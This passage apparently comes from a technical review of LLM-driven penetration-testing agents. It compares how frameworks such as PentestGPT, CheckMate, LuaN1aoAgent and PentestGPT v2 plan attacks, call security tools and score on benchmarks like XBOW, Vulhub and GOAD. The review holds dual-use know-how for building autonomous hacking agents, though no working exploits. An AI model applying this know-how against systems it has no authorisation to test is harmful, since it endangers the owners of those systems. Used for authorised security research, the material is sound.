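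Retrying only helps if the planner has information about why the last attempt failed. In the sub-agent-autopt framework, the executor reported so little about its failures that the planner often assigned nearly the same task again. Peng and colleagues recorded 801 tool calls in the framework's only success on a hard challenge.

Deciding when to stop is also difficult. XBow-Competition, a framework built on the coding agent Kimi CLI, treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the test. When Peng and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2, the model sometimes started writing a summary after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed. Agents can also stop because they mistake a failed attempt for a success. Eight of the 13 frameworks produced a false flag on at least one challenge, for example by mistaking an encoded string for the real flag. A contest server can reject a false flag, but this check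 isn't available on a real client's network because there is no flag to find.

### A terminal, a script runner or 115 tools

A bare terminal is the most flexible tool to give a model, because the model can enter any command. With a script runner, the model must write a short program for each action. Specialised tools each do a particular security job, such as scanning a website for one type of flaw, and the model only has to choose a tool and fill in its settings.

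The Peng comparison includes two systems built on Claude Code. The baseline had a terminal, while Tinyctfer had to test vulnerabilities through a Python script runner. On one medium-difficulty challenge, the baseline could send a test input and read the website's reply immediately. Tinyctfer had to write a script, run it and then retrieve the result, and a mistake in the script could spoil the test.

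Tinyctfer also lost information on that challenge. When the website rejected an input, its reply identified the character it would not accept. The baseline saw the full reply and could adjust its next attempt, but Tinyctfer's script recorded only that the input was blocked. A better script would have printed the whole reply, but each new script could omit something important.

These logs show how a script runner can slow an agent down, but overall the baseline scored 69 points and Tinyctfer scored 68. The baseline led 36 to 24 on medium challenges, and Tinyctfer did better on easy and hard ones. The systems also had different prompts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the interface. Scripts are valuable for work that needs programming logic, but the problem here was having to use them even for simple checks.

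Peng and colleagues tested the number of tools more directly. They ran CyberStrikeAI, a framework with a large collection of security tools, once with 30 tools and once with 115:

| Difficulty | Maximum points | 30 tools | 115 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| Medium | 54 | 27 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 55 | 58 |

The three-point difference equals the score for one flag on a medium challenge, and the larger tool set's five points on hard challenges come from one success in eight tries. The experiment provides no good evidence that the 85 extra tools helped overall.

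The model didn't always use the tools it was given. On a medium challenge, the 115-tool version never called the tool designed for the flaw and spent most of its rounds on general-purpose ones. It failed both times, whereas the 30-tool version succeeded at least once. Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Claude Code, which often wrote its own web requests when thousands of ready-made scanning templates were available. They suspect that specialised tools appear too rarely in the training data.

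When limited to 30 tools, the model wrote code to replace some of the missing ones. Python's share of its calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones. This worked well enough to match the version with more tools on easy and medium challenges combined, where the two versions scored 55 and 53.

On hard challenges, general tools no longer compensated for the lack of specialised ones. The 30-tool version solved none, and the two coding-agent baselines, which relied mainly on general tools, each succeeded once in eight tries. Peng and colleagues conclude that improvised code cannot replace specialised tools at this level. They may be right, but the 115-tool version hardly did better. The backbone model seems to have limited performance more than the tools did. CTFSOLVER's score on hard challenges rose from 10 to 25 when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6.

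Some actions also need more than a tool that sends one request and returns one reply. Such a tool can't keep a connection open to a captured machine or show a web page that loads fully only in a browser. AutoPentest, another framework that Peng and colleagues review, provides both a persistent terminal session and a browser that the model can control.

In CheckMate, Wang and colleagues try to make specialised tools easier to use by turning each one into a predefined action, with a fixed command structure and a few blanks. An action becomes available only when its conditions are met, such as when a scan has identified the software it applies to. The planner fills in the critical blanks, so the model has less opportunity to invent a setting. PentestGPT v2, a later system from Deng and colleagues, also restricts how the model calls tools, through typed interfaces. Predefined actions should reduce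 errors in routine commands, but someone has to write them, and they can't cover an attack nobody anticipated.

### PentestEval and the cost of removing the person

In *PentestEval* (2025), Yang, Cheng and colleagues, including Deng, measured what happened when software replaced PentestGPT's human operator. The benchmark's 12 scenarios are vulnerable web environments based on real incidents, and most require a chain of two to five steps. The researchers divided penetration testing into six stages and had security experts write reference answers, which produced 346 tasks.

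Nine language models were first tested on each stage separately. Each model received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake couldn't affect a later score. Information collection was not scored because standard tools do most of it.

| Stage | What the model has to produce | Measure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Description of the target | None | – |
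| Weakness gathering | List of possible weaknesses | Overlap with experts' list | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | Weaknesses that apply to this target | Overlap with experts' list | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Priority for each weakness | Rank correlation with experts | 0.25 |
| Exploit generation | Script or command for the attack | Share with the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Repaired script or command | Share that runs after repair | About 0.6 |

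For a model's list *M* and the experts' list *E*, the overlap is

|*M* ∩ *E*| / |*M* ∪ *E*|,

the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list has ten weaknesses and five of them match, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The measure penalises a model for irrelevant suggestions as well as omissions. On average, the models found 45% of the experts' weaknesses but added many that didn't belong.

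The rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)),

where *N* is the number of weaknesses and *d* is the difference between the model's and the experts' ranking of each one. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Yang and colleagues sometimes describe the 0.25 as a 25% success rate, which it is not. The formula is also exact only when there are no ties, and a priority scale with five levels produces many.

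In the stage results, models could usually repair a syntax error in a script or command within five attempts by reading the error message. But although 69% of the first versions ran without syntax errors, far fewer achieved the intended effect. In nearly half of the failed exploits, the model had left out required settings. In about a third, it had changed or removed unusual characters that the attack depended on, apparently taking them for mistakes. Such an exploit may run without an error message, so a framework that retries only after a crash will miss the problem.

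About half of the filtering errors involved version numbers. Models often misinterpreted a range of affected versions written in mathematical symbols, but interpreted the same range correctly when it was written in words. A perceptor could prevent some of these errors by rewriting the range in words, or ordinary code could compare the versions.

Yang and colleagues then tested complete systems. Three security experts each used the manual version of PentestGPT. In the automatic version, an execution agent carried out PentestGPT's suggestions and returned the target's responses. The researchers also built a simple pipeline that ran the stages in a fixed order, without coordinating them or returning to earlier ones. Every system used GPT-4o and received the same verified information about the target. Each had three runs per scenario, 36 in total, and a run succeeded only if it reached the end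 of the attack chain.

| System | Success rate | Successful runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, manual | 39% | 14 |
| PentestGPT, automatic | 31% | 11 |
| Fixed-order pipeline | 31% | 11 |
| VulnBot | 6% | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 3% | 1 |

The run counts are calculated from the published percentages. PentestGPT had only three fewer successful runs when automatic execution replaced the person, a difference that could be due to chance. Both versions solved six scenarios at least once, but the manual version solved three of them in every run, while the automatic version did so for only one. The person may therefore have made PentestGPT more consistent without increasing the number of scenarios it could solve.

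After reading the logs, Yang and colleagues blame planning for the poor results of VulnBot and PentestAgent. Both systems gave the model broad instructions and let it organise the test, and it often skipped stages or completed them only partly. In particular, it tended to look for well-known vulnerabilities and common types of flaw without first studying the application. Automatic execution alone can't explain the poor results, since the automatic PentestGPT and the fixed-order pipeline also ran without a person.

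In one scenario, the entry point was a hidden page whose address appeared only in the website's source code. The pipeline found it because its weakness-gathering stage required the model to examine all the available evidence. PentestGPT found it after much unrelated probing, and PentestAgent never did. The example fits the explanation well, but the researchers did not test that explanation by adding a compulsory weakness-gathering stage to either of the failing systems. Wang and colleagues saw PentestAgent get further than PentestGPT on different targets.

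The researchers also gave the pipeline the experts' answers for some stages. With the correct list of weaknesses, its success rate rose from 31% to 50%. Adding correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding correct priorities raised it to 67%. Yang and colleagues say that decision-making brought the largest improvement, but the 67% reflects all three corrections. The list of weaknesses added about seven successful runs, filtering added one, and priorities added five. A third of the runs failed even with a correct plan, which suggests that writing a working exploit is difficult.

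### Automatic versions of PentestGPT

The execution agent in PentestEval is one of several attempts to automate PentestGPT. The version in the Peng comparison, from an outside project called GH05TCREW, scored 18 of 130 points, the lowest of all 15 systems. It succeeded in nine of its 18 attempts at easy challenges and solved nothing harder. This is much worse than one would expect from PentestEval, but the two evaluations used different target information, backbone models and automation code.

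Wang and colleagues still had a person operate PentestGPT, but limited them to tasks such as accepting default options, running the suggested commands and reporting the results. On 120 Vulhub targets, PentestGPT's performance fell sharply after the first of 11 milestones, finding the services running on the target. Unlike in PentestEval, PentestGPT had to gather its own information about each target.

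In the official repository's main description, Deng and colleagues present PentestGPT 1.0 as an agent that uses Claude Code or Codex to reason and run tools by itself. For a capture-the-flag challenge, it performs reconnaissance and exploitation, then writes up the solution. For a penetration test, it identifies the client's systems, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a report. Each stage receives the previous stage's findings, and a user can save and resume a session.

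PentestGPT's *Claude guide* for developers says the older fixed-stage code is gone. The current framework, described separately in the project's repository, starts a fresh supervisor agent to choose one task and a fresh executor agent to carry it out. Ordinary code checks the evidence, controls retries and saves the results in a database. This addresses a weakness of the original design, in which the model could lose a finding whenever it rewrote the task tree. Both agents have full access to their environment, so the user has to isolate the whole installation.

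Little published evidence shows how well the current code performs. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT solved 90 of the 104 XBOW challenges in December 2025, but they label this a historical result that doesn't guarantee the same performance now. PentestGPT's website lists the 228.6% improvement next to its description of the autonomous agent, although that figure comes from the original version.

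## How frameworks represent a plan: state machines, task graphs and classical planners

The task tree gave PentestGPT a written plan, but the model that followed the plan also had to rewrite it after every step. Later frameworks store plans in other forms, and some use ordinary code for part of the planning. The differences matter most when a task fails, because the framework then has to determine which tasks it can still do.

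### Planning from the history alone

In a plain ReAct loop, the history of thoughts, actions and results is the only plan. Splitting the loop among several components doesn't necessarily change this. In AutoAttacker, which Peng and colleagues review, one component summarises the history, another picks the next action and a third carries it out, but none keeps a separate record of open tasks.

This arrangement needs no upkeep, and the model can change direction as soon as a result comes in. Peng and colleagues found that it often solved easy challenges quickly. In a longer test, though, an untried idea may exist only as a sentence far back in the history, where the model can easily overlook it.

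Wang and colleagues saw this kind of drift in Claude Code, even though it keeps a to-do list by default. It would search one collection of exploits, switch abruptly to another, download a script and then abandon it to write a new one for something else. Its routine scans were also inconsistent, covering every port (a numbered network entry point) in one session and only a thousand in another. A human tester who finds a web application would normally identify its version, list the known exploits for that version and choose the most promising. Claude Code sometimes skipped these steps and wrote an exploit from memory, which was occasionally faster but made errors more likely.

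### AutoPT's state machine

One remedy is to fix the order of the work in advance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPT*, did this with a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a limited number of states and follows set rules for moving between them. AutoPT has five states:

1. Scanning runs an open-source scanner to get a list of possible vulnerabilities.
2. Selection tidies the list and picks the most likely vulnerability.
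3. Reconnaissance gathers information about that vulnerability.
4. Exploitation tries to use it.
5. Check examines the result and determines where to go next.

If *s* is the current state and *r* is the result of the work done in it, the next state is

*s*′ = δ(*s*, *r*),

where δ is the set of transition rules. An agent does the work in some states, and fixed rules handle routine work in others. The model therefore has some freedom within a state, but the designer decides which states can follow it. After a failed attempt, the machine can return to an earlier state and try again.

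Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 Vulhub environments covering ten common categories of web vulnerability. With GPT-4o mini as the model, AutoPT completed 41% of the tasks and a ReAct agent completed 22%, a difference equivalent to about four of the 20 targets. AutoPT also reduced model fees by 71.6%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to shorter contexts, since each state needs only part of the history, and to the whole test no longer being ruined when the agent gets stuck on one sub-task. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison covers the complete system, including its prompts, so it can't show how much the fixed order contributed. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger one may need less guidance.

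The main weakness of a state machine is that its designer has to anticipate every useful transition. AutoPT selects from the scanner's list, so it has no obvious way to pursue a flaw that the scanner missed. It also has no state for work after the break-in, because Wu and colleagues left that out of the task. A designer can add more states. RefPentester, another framework in Peng and colleagues' review, has seven phases and rules for jumping ahead or going back. PentestAgent is stricter than either, because it gathers information, analyses vulnerabilities and attempts exploitation in that order and cannot return to an earlier stage.

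### One failed task in a list, a tree and a graph

An invented example shows what different plans can recover from. Suppose an attack has five tasks:

- A: survey the target.
- B: search its public files for a password.
- C: find the login page.
- D: log in, which requires the results of both B and C.
- E: read the flag, which requires D.

Here is the same plan in three forms:

```
List     A, B, C, D, E

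Tree     A
         |-- B
         |-- C
             |-- D
                 |-- E

Graph    A -> B      B -> D      D -> E
         A -> C      C -> D
```

Suppose B fails because the files contain no password. A program that follows the list strictly stops there, although it could still do C. A program that moves on after a failure completes C and then attempts D without a password. A model reading the list might notice the problem, but the list doesn't record that D needs B.

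The tree handles the first part better. The framework marks B as failed, returns to A and takes the other branch, where it finds the login page. But D can have only one parent, here C, so D looks ready once C is complete, even though the password is still missing. If D were under B instead, the framework would drop D and E as soon as B failed, and the tree would not show that C's result was relevant to them.

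A task is ready only when every task with an arrow to it is complete. After B fails, C can still go ahead, but D stays blocked. The planner can then add a new task, F, to look for a password elsewhere, and replace the arrow from B to D with one from F to D. When F succeeds, D becomes ready, and the framework does not have to find the login page again.

The idea for F still has to come from the model. The graph's arrows can also be wrong. If the login page lets anyone in, the arrow from B to D blocks a task that could succeed immediately. A model can draw a wrong arrow as easily as it can write a bad list.

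### VulnBot's graphs and phases

VulnBot plans with a task graph. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means its arrows never form a loop, so no task can depend on itself, even indirectly. According to Peng and colleagues, the nodes can hold instructions, actions, states or important information, and the arrows show how they depend on each other. The model updates the graph after execution and can add or change tasks when something fails.

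VulnBot goes through reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation in a fixed order, with a separate task graph for each phase. A written summary carries the main findings into the next phase. VulnBot gathers information before drawing its initial graph, which Peng and colleagues consider a strength because the plan can then fit the target. LuaN1aoAgent and the automated PentestGPT start planning with much less information.

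The fixed phases undo much of this benefit. If reconnaissance misses an important page, rearranging the scanning phase's tasks won't reveal it. The exploitation phase then receives an incomplete list of weaknesses, which rearranging its own tasks can't fix either. In the five-task example, VulnBot could recover from B's failure if a replacement belonged in the same phase, but not if finding one required going back to an earlier phase.

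VulnBot scored 27 of 130 points in the Peng comparison and solved no hard challenges. Peng and colleagues say the dependence between phases was a major reason, but the stalled commands described earlier also hurt its performance. Its score is therefore weak evidence against task graphs in general.

### LuaN1aoAgent's two graphs

LuaN1aoAgent stores its plan and the reasons behind it in separate graphs. The task graph records what the agent has done and still needs to do, and the causal graph records what the agent has found and what it infers from those findings.

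According to its project page, *LuaN1aoAgent* gives each task one of five states: pending, in progress, completed, failed or deprecated. After each step, the planner produces small edits that add a task, update one or mark one as deprecated, and a program applies them. Because the planner doesn't rewrite the whole graph, it is less likely than PentestGPT to lose a result. The program also uses the graph's arrows to work out which tasks can run in parallel. Because the plan is structured data, a person can review and change it before the agent continues.

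A component called the reflector examines the result of each task and classifies any failure. Peng and colleagues explain that a failure of strategy, unlike a minor error, triggers a separate replanner for the affected branch. The rest of the graph stays in place.

The causal graph has a chain of four kinds of node:

evidence → hypothesis → vulnerability → exploit.

An open port normally used by a database is evidence for the hypothesis that the target runs that database. A successful check could lead to a vulnerability, such as a weak password, and then to an exploit. Each arrow has a confidence score. In the project page's example, the arrow from the port to the database has a score of 0.8. The scores are meant to discourage the agent from attacking on a guess, but they depend on a language model's judgement, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the hypothesis will be correct 80% of the time.

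Later tasks receive the causal graph as part of their context, so a finding from one branch remains available to the others. This is useful when an attack combines several flaws. Peng and colleagues give the example of a hard challenge in which the agent had to keep several partial findings and use them together.

But storing a result doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. On an easy challenge, LuaN1aoAgent often gained higher privileges and then kept trying to get further into the system. It ignored important information it had already collected from the homepage, and failed. Peng and colleagues warn that a model may concentrate on the unfinished tasks in a graph and neglect the results of the finished ones.

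### CheckMate and classical planning

In both graph-based frameworks, a language model still decides what the tasks are and how they depend on each other. CheckMate, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, gives much of this work to a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions.

A classical planner needs a set of known facts and a library of actions. Every action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before it can run, and effects, eff(*a*), which become true afterwards. In the simple version that CheckMate uses, an action is possible in state *S* if

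pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*,

and the state after it is

*S*′ = *S* ∪ eff(*a*).

The planner searches for a chain of possible actions that ends in a state containing the goal. In the five-task example, logging in would have "login page known" and "password known" as preconditions and "access gained" as its effect. The planner could use that action only once both facts were in the state, so nobody would have to draw an arrow to D.

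Classical planning assumes that the planner knows everything relevant at the start and that each action has a predictable result, but neither is true in penetration testing. Earlier researchers modeled this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to what a scan might find or whether an exploit will work, but the calculations become unmanageable on large problems and the probabilities are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues' method, "classical planning+", instead allows an action's effects to remain unknown until the action has run.

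CheckMate starts with what it knows about the target, which may be only a network address, and repeats the following cycle:

1. The planner checks whether it can already reach the goal. If so, CheckMate carries out the sequence.
2. Otherwise, the planner goes through the entire library, finds every action it can reach from the current state and lists the first step towards each.
3. A language model chooses one step from the list.
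4. An agent carries it out, using the predefined command for that action.
5. Code converts structured output into new facts, and a language model does the same for free text. CheckMate adds the facts to the state.

The cycle ends when CheckMate reaches the goal or runs out of actions. The language model still chooses the next step, but only from actions that the planner has found to be possible. After the failed password search in the example, the list would still contain the library's other methods of searching for a password, so the model wouldn't need to remember them.

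The planner can apply its rules correctly and still select the wrong actions if its facts are wrong. For example, if the model misreads a web page and reports the wrong software, the planner will select actions for software the target doesn't run. The published algorithm adds facts but has no step for removing one that turns out to be false.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate and PentestGPT on the same 120 Vulhub targets, which they had selected at random and stripped of names that could reveal their origin. They also compared CheckMate with PentestAgent, CAI, AutoPentester and the coding agents Claude Code (using Sonnet 4.5), Codex (using o4-mini) and Gemini Code Assist (using Gemini 2.5 Pro). The researchers read the record of each test and judged which of the 11 milestones the system had reached.

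CheckMate reached the seventh milestone, an interactive session on the target with ordinary user rights, in 88% of its attempts. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% over Claude Code, the best of the other systems, which suggests that Claude Code succeeded around 70% of the time. The remaining systems rarely got past the fourth milestone, obtaining a method of exploitation. They used different backbone models, so the comparison with Claude Code is more informative.

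**Cost and consistency.** The researchers compared fees and time on 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete, using the same model settings. They also ran tasks three times to see how much the results varied:

| Measure | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average model fees per task | $0.68 | About $1.45 |
| Average time per task | 7.75 minutes | About 17 minutes |
| Tasks completed in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
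| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

Claude Code's fees and time are calculated from the reported savings of 53% and 54%. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the cost of a CheckMate run typically differed from the average by about 13%. The perfect score for consistency probably comes from tasks that CheckMate was already known to solve. It can't describe the full benchmark, where 12% of CheckMate's attempts failed to reach an interactive session.

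One target, an old version of the messaging software ActiveMQ, shows where the savings came from. CheckMate finished in three steps: it scanned every port, confirmed the software version and chose a matching exploit. Claude Code took 26 steps. Its first scan failed because it lacked administrator rights, and it wrote its own scanning programs instead of repeating the scan with those rights. It checked a small range of ports, then larger ones, and found the right port late. It then kept switching between methods and missed the most suitable exploit.

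Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of improving Claude Code. One version could search a knowledge base describing more than 14,000 specialised tools. The other kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. The researchers ran each system three times on 20 tasks.

All of the systems, including plain Claude Code, gained remote access at least once. CheckMate had the lowest median cost and time, and the other two additions also made Claude Code more efficient. The experiment therefore supports classical planning as a way to save time and money, but provides little evidence about whether it lets an agent solve harder targets.

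The planner's contribution is also uncertain, because CheckMate combines a planner with a library of ready-made commands. The knowledge-base version gave Claude Code information about specialised tools, but the model still had to find the right entry and write the command. A clearer test would give Claude Code the same library without the planner. If Claude Code then performed as well as CheckMate, most of the benefit would come from the library.

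### Who writes the actions?

A classical planner can be guaranteed to find a valid sequence of actions if one exists using only the actions in its library. When CheckMate runs out of actions, its algorithm reports the challenge as unsolvable.

Whoever writes an action has to state its preconditions and what it may reveal. Existing collections of exploits and scanning templates make this easier, since many entries already name the software they apply to. But a missing precondition can make the planner offer a useless action, and an unnecessary one can stop it from offering an action that would have worked. The action library also needs new entries as researchers disclose new flaws.

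Wang and colleagues consider fixed lists of skills and states too restrictive for penetration testing, but they also think that leaving everything to a language model makes the system hard to improve methodically. They suggest research into extracting structured knowledge automatically. If a language model did the extraction, its errors could enter the library, although people could check the entries before a test and reuse them afterwards.

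Vulhub favours CheckMate in one respect, because ready-made exploits exist for many of the benchmark's flaws. CheckMate was not one of the 13 frameworks in the Peng comparison, so its performance on XBOW's newly written flaws is unknown. Most Vulhub targets contain a single vulnerable application and may offer no route to the later milestones, such as moving to another machine. A planner should help most in long attacks with many dependencies, and Vulhub has few such attacks.

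### When replanning helped

The Peng comparison offers a broader view of planning. Ten of the 13 used a linear plan, in which the agent follows one main path and adjusts it along the way:

| Plan | Framework | Total points (of 130) | Points on hard challenges (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ten frameworks | 32 to 88 | 0 to 10 |
| Tree | PentestGPT, automated | 18 | 0 |
| Separate graph for each phase | VulnBot | 27 | 0 |
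| Task graph and causal graph | LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 15 |

The two graph-based frameworks came second and second to last among the 13, so the form of the plan doesn't determine the score. CTFSOLVER, which came first, follows a fixed sequence of exploration, vulnerability prediction and exploitation. It has no dedicated mechanism for revising the overall plan, but its agents respond to tool results as they work, and several try different ideas in parallel.

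A separate planner helped little when it knew almost nothing about the target. Part of newmapta's process produced general steps, such as gathering information and then looking for vulnerabilities, which a designer could have written into the prompt. CHYing ran a fixed set of information-gathering scripts before planning, but they didn't search for hidden directories, and the planner built its attack around its starting address. In CTFSOLVER and SickHackShark, an agent decided what information to gather before suggesting an attack. Peng and colleagues found that the resulting plans usually contained correct and useful guidance, though this approach cost more.

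Some frameworks revised their plans often without gaining much. Cruiser's reflector suggested four steps at a time, but the executor usually took only the next one before the reflector suggested four more. Old suggestions, many of them nearly identical, piled up in the context. CHYing was supposed to explore several paths but in practice followed one. Its planner typically offered two options with confidence ratings, and the main agent often just took the higher-rated one.

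In LuaN1aoAgent, feedback changed the graphs that later tasks depended on, so the agent had less opportunity to ignore it. Peng and colleagues consider this the most effective feedback design they examined. With the common backbone model, LuaN1aoAgent scored highest on hard challenges, earning 15 points from three successes in eight tries. The next-best frameworks had two successes. On easy challenges, LuaN1aoAgent scored 26 of 36 points, fewer than either plain coding agent, so its more elaborate planning brought no visible advantage there.

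One extra success on a hard challenge could easily be luck. LuaN1aoAgent differs from the other frameworks in its prompts, tools and division of work as well as its plan, and Peng and colleagues did not test it without the graphs. The explanation may also be simpler, because in their logs SickHackShark, which has a linear plan, completed an attack involving several flaws after its framework repeatedly put saved notes back into the model's context.

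## PentestGPT v2: search guided by estimated difficulty

A task graph shows which tasks an agent can do next, but not which are worth the effort. Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that agents waste much of their effort because they can't judge how hard a task is while they are working on it. Their second framework, PentestGPT v2, scores the difficulty of each possible line of attack and uses the score to decide whether to attack, gather more information or give up.

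### Why 200 runs failed

Deng and colleagues started with existing systems. They listed 28 candidates, found that ten met their criteria, and tested five. They also sorted 200 failed runs by cause, separating failures that better engineering could have prevented from those it could not.

Better tooling could have prevented 42% of the failures, which Deng and colleagues call Type A. In these runs, the agent lacked a tool or a piece of knowledge, gave a tool the wrong settings or misread its output. The other 58%, called Type B, came from poor planning or losing track of the attack, and persisted regardless of the agent's tools. Some agents committed to a path too early because they couldn't tell whether it would take three steps or 30. Others misjudged when they had enough information to attack. In long runs, agents also lost earlier findings that the attack depended on.

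The proportions depend on the length of the task. On the short XBOW challenges, success mostly depends on using the right tool correctly. In a long attack on GOAD, each step adds a chance to choose the wrong path or lose a password. An agent that chooses well 90% of the time and can't recover from a bad choice would get through two steps 81% of the time, but ten steps only 35%. Planning failures would therefore probably have made up less than 58% of a sample with more short challenges.

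Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to one root cause: agents can't estimate difficulty during the attack. They say this problem hardly depends on the backbone model. Human testers don't know the difficulty in advance either, but they notice when five exploits in a row have failed or when a scan has confirmed a vulnerable version. PentestGPT v2 tries to turn such signals into numbers.

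### Typed tools and a store of facts

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent with three main parts: a tool layer, a planner and a memory system. The tool layer is meant to address Type A failures. It covers 38 security tools, each with a typed interface that specifies the tool's inputs and output format. The interface also states what must be true before the agent uses the tool and what should be true afterwards. Code can reject an invalid setting before the tool runs, and the model receives structured results instead of raw text.

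The layer also contains "skills", which combine several tool calls into a common routine and try an alternative if the preferred tool fails. A knowledge base supplies tool manuals, known exploits sorted by software version and general descriptions of attack methods. Deng and colleagues kept published solutions to practice machines out of the knowledge base, although the backbone model may have seen some in training. They don't claim that any of these techniques is new.

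The memory system keeps a database of facts outside the context window. It records hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities, and links each entry to the point in the attack where the agent found it. A password stays in the database throughout the test, so the model no longer has to copy it as it did with the original task tree.

For each step, the framework builds a new context from the path so far, the current state, the stored facts about the target, and short summaries of neighbouring branches. Once the context window is about 40% full, a model starts summarising the less relevant material. Above 70%, the framework removes older parts of the path but keeps the findings.

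The 40% limit comes from a separate experiment with 50 short tasks, such as finding a password in earlier output and trying it. Deng and colleagues filled different shares of the context window with realistic tool output and measured how often the models followed the instruction correctly. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are older than the models in the main evaluation, so the limit may not apply to newer ones.

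### The difficulty index

The planner combines four measurements of each branch into a Task Difficulty Index:

TDI = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

A higher value means a harder branch. All four measurements run from 0 to 1:

- *H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, relative to the other active branches. The model estimates the steps for each branch, and the framework rescales the estimates so that the shortest branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
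- *E* is the strength of the evidence, averaged along the path. A working password scores 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with an available exploit 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw 0.5 and a mere guess 0.3. A path with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 therefore has an *E* of 0.475.
- *C* is the share of the context window in use.
- *S* is the branch's past success rate, smoothed so that one early failure doesn't reduce it to zero. The usual formula is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). Five successes in eight attempts give 0.6, and no successes in three give 0.2.

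Here is the calculation for two invented branches:

| Measurement | Branch A | Adds to TDI | Branch B | Adds to TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining steps, *H* | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Evidence, *E* | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Context load, *C* | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Past success, *S* | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| TDI | | 0.26 | | 0.74 |

If a branch's difficulty score is below 0.3, the agent commits to the branch and tries to exploit it, as it would with branch A. If the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, as it would with branch B. For scores in between, the framework shows the model the score and its four parts and lets it choose. For example, the model may attack if the evidence for the branch is strong, or run another scan if it is weak.

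### Choosing and dropping branches

The planner selects a branch before the index determines what the agent does on it. The planner keeps a tree of discovered facts, untested ideas and completed actions. Ordinary code maintains the tree, so the model can't corrupt it by rewriting it.

Each branch has a promise score *φ* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is to lead to a break-in. The model sets the initial value for an untested idea, considering how serious the suspected flaw is, whether an exploit exists and whether its requirements are met. After each action, the framework updates the score:

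new *φ* = 0.7*φ* + 0.3*r*,

where *r* is 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0.1 for a failure. The planner then selects the branch with the highest value of

*φ* + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*) − 0.5 · TDI,

where *N* is the total number of actions so far and *n* is the number on that branch. The middle term is a bonus for branches the agent has rarely tried. It comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, and prevents the planner from ignoring a branch forever because of a poor first impression. Deng and colleagues added the last term, the penalty for difficulty.

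Suppose branch A has a promise of 0.7 after eight actions and branch B has a promise of 0.4 after three:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bonus for few tries | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Difficulty penalty | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Total | 1.34 | 1.29 |

The planner narrowly chooses A. Without the difficulty penalty, B would have scored higher, 1.66 to 1.47. If the next action on A is only a partial success, A's promise drops to 0.64 and its bonus shrinks, while B's bonus grows. If the difficulty scores stay the same, B now leads 1.32 to 1.25. The agent switches to B and looks for more information there instead of attacking, because B's index is above 0.6.

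When an attack succeeds, the captured machine becomes the start of a new subtree, and the planner passes any new passwords to the branches that could use them. The planner abandons a branch whose index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent later finds a password that might help.

The published numbers make this pruning rule hard to trigger. The lowest evidence score on the paper's scale is 0.3, so even a branch with the longest estimated route and almost no past success has an index of at most about 0.71 + 0.2*C*. To exceed 0.8, the context window would have to be more than 45% full, but v2 starts compressing the context at around 40%. After exactly three failures, the usual smoothing formula would raise that threshold to 65%. Deng and colleagues still report that v2 pruned an average of 4.2 branches per machine on the PentestGPT benchmark. Either its context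 window was often more than 45% full, or the software calculates the index differently from how the paper describes.

Pruning can also discard the right path. PlayerTwo, the only machine in the PentestGPT benchmark that v2 didn't solve, runs a game with its own undocumented communication protocol. The agent identified the service, but the planner dropped the branch after three failed attempts to probe it. Impossible tasks and merely unfamiliar ones can both produce repeated failures and a long estimated route, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't be used to distinguish them.

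### Results against earlier systems

Deng and colleagues compared v2 with the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot. They ran every system with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without its extended reasoning mode, and repeated each test three times. These are the results for Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning:

| System | XBOW challenges solved | Machines solved (of 13) | GOAD hosts captured (of 5) |
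|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | 54% | 7 | 2 |
| AutoPT | 51% | 8 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| VulnBot | 58% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 91% | 12 | 4 |

The advantage was consistent across models. In its weakest configuration, v2 solved 76% of XBOW, while no earlier system exceeded 61% in any configuration. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, v2 solved 85% of the XBOW challenges and matched the Opus results on the other two benchmarks.

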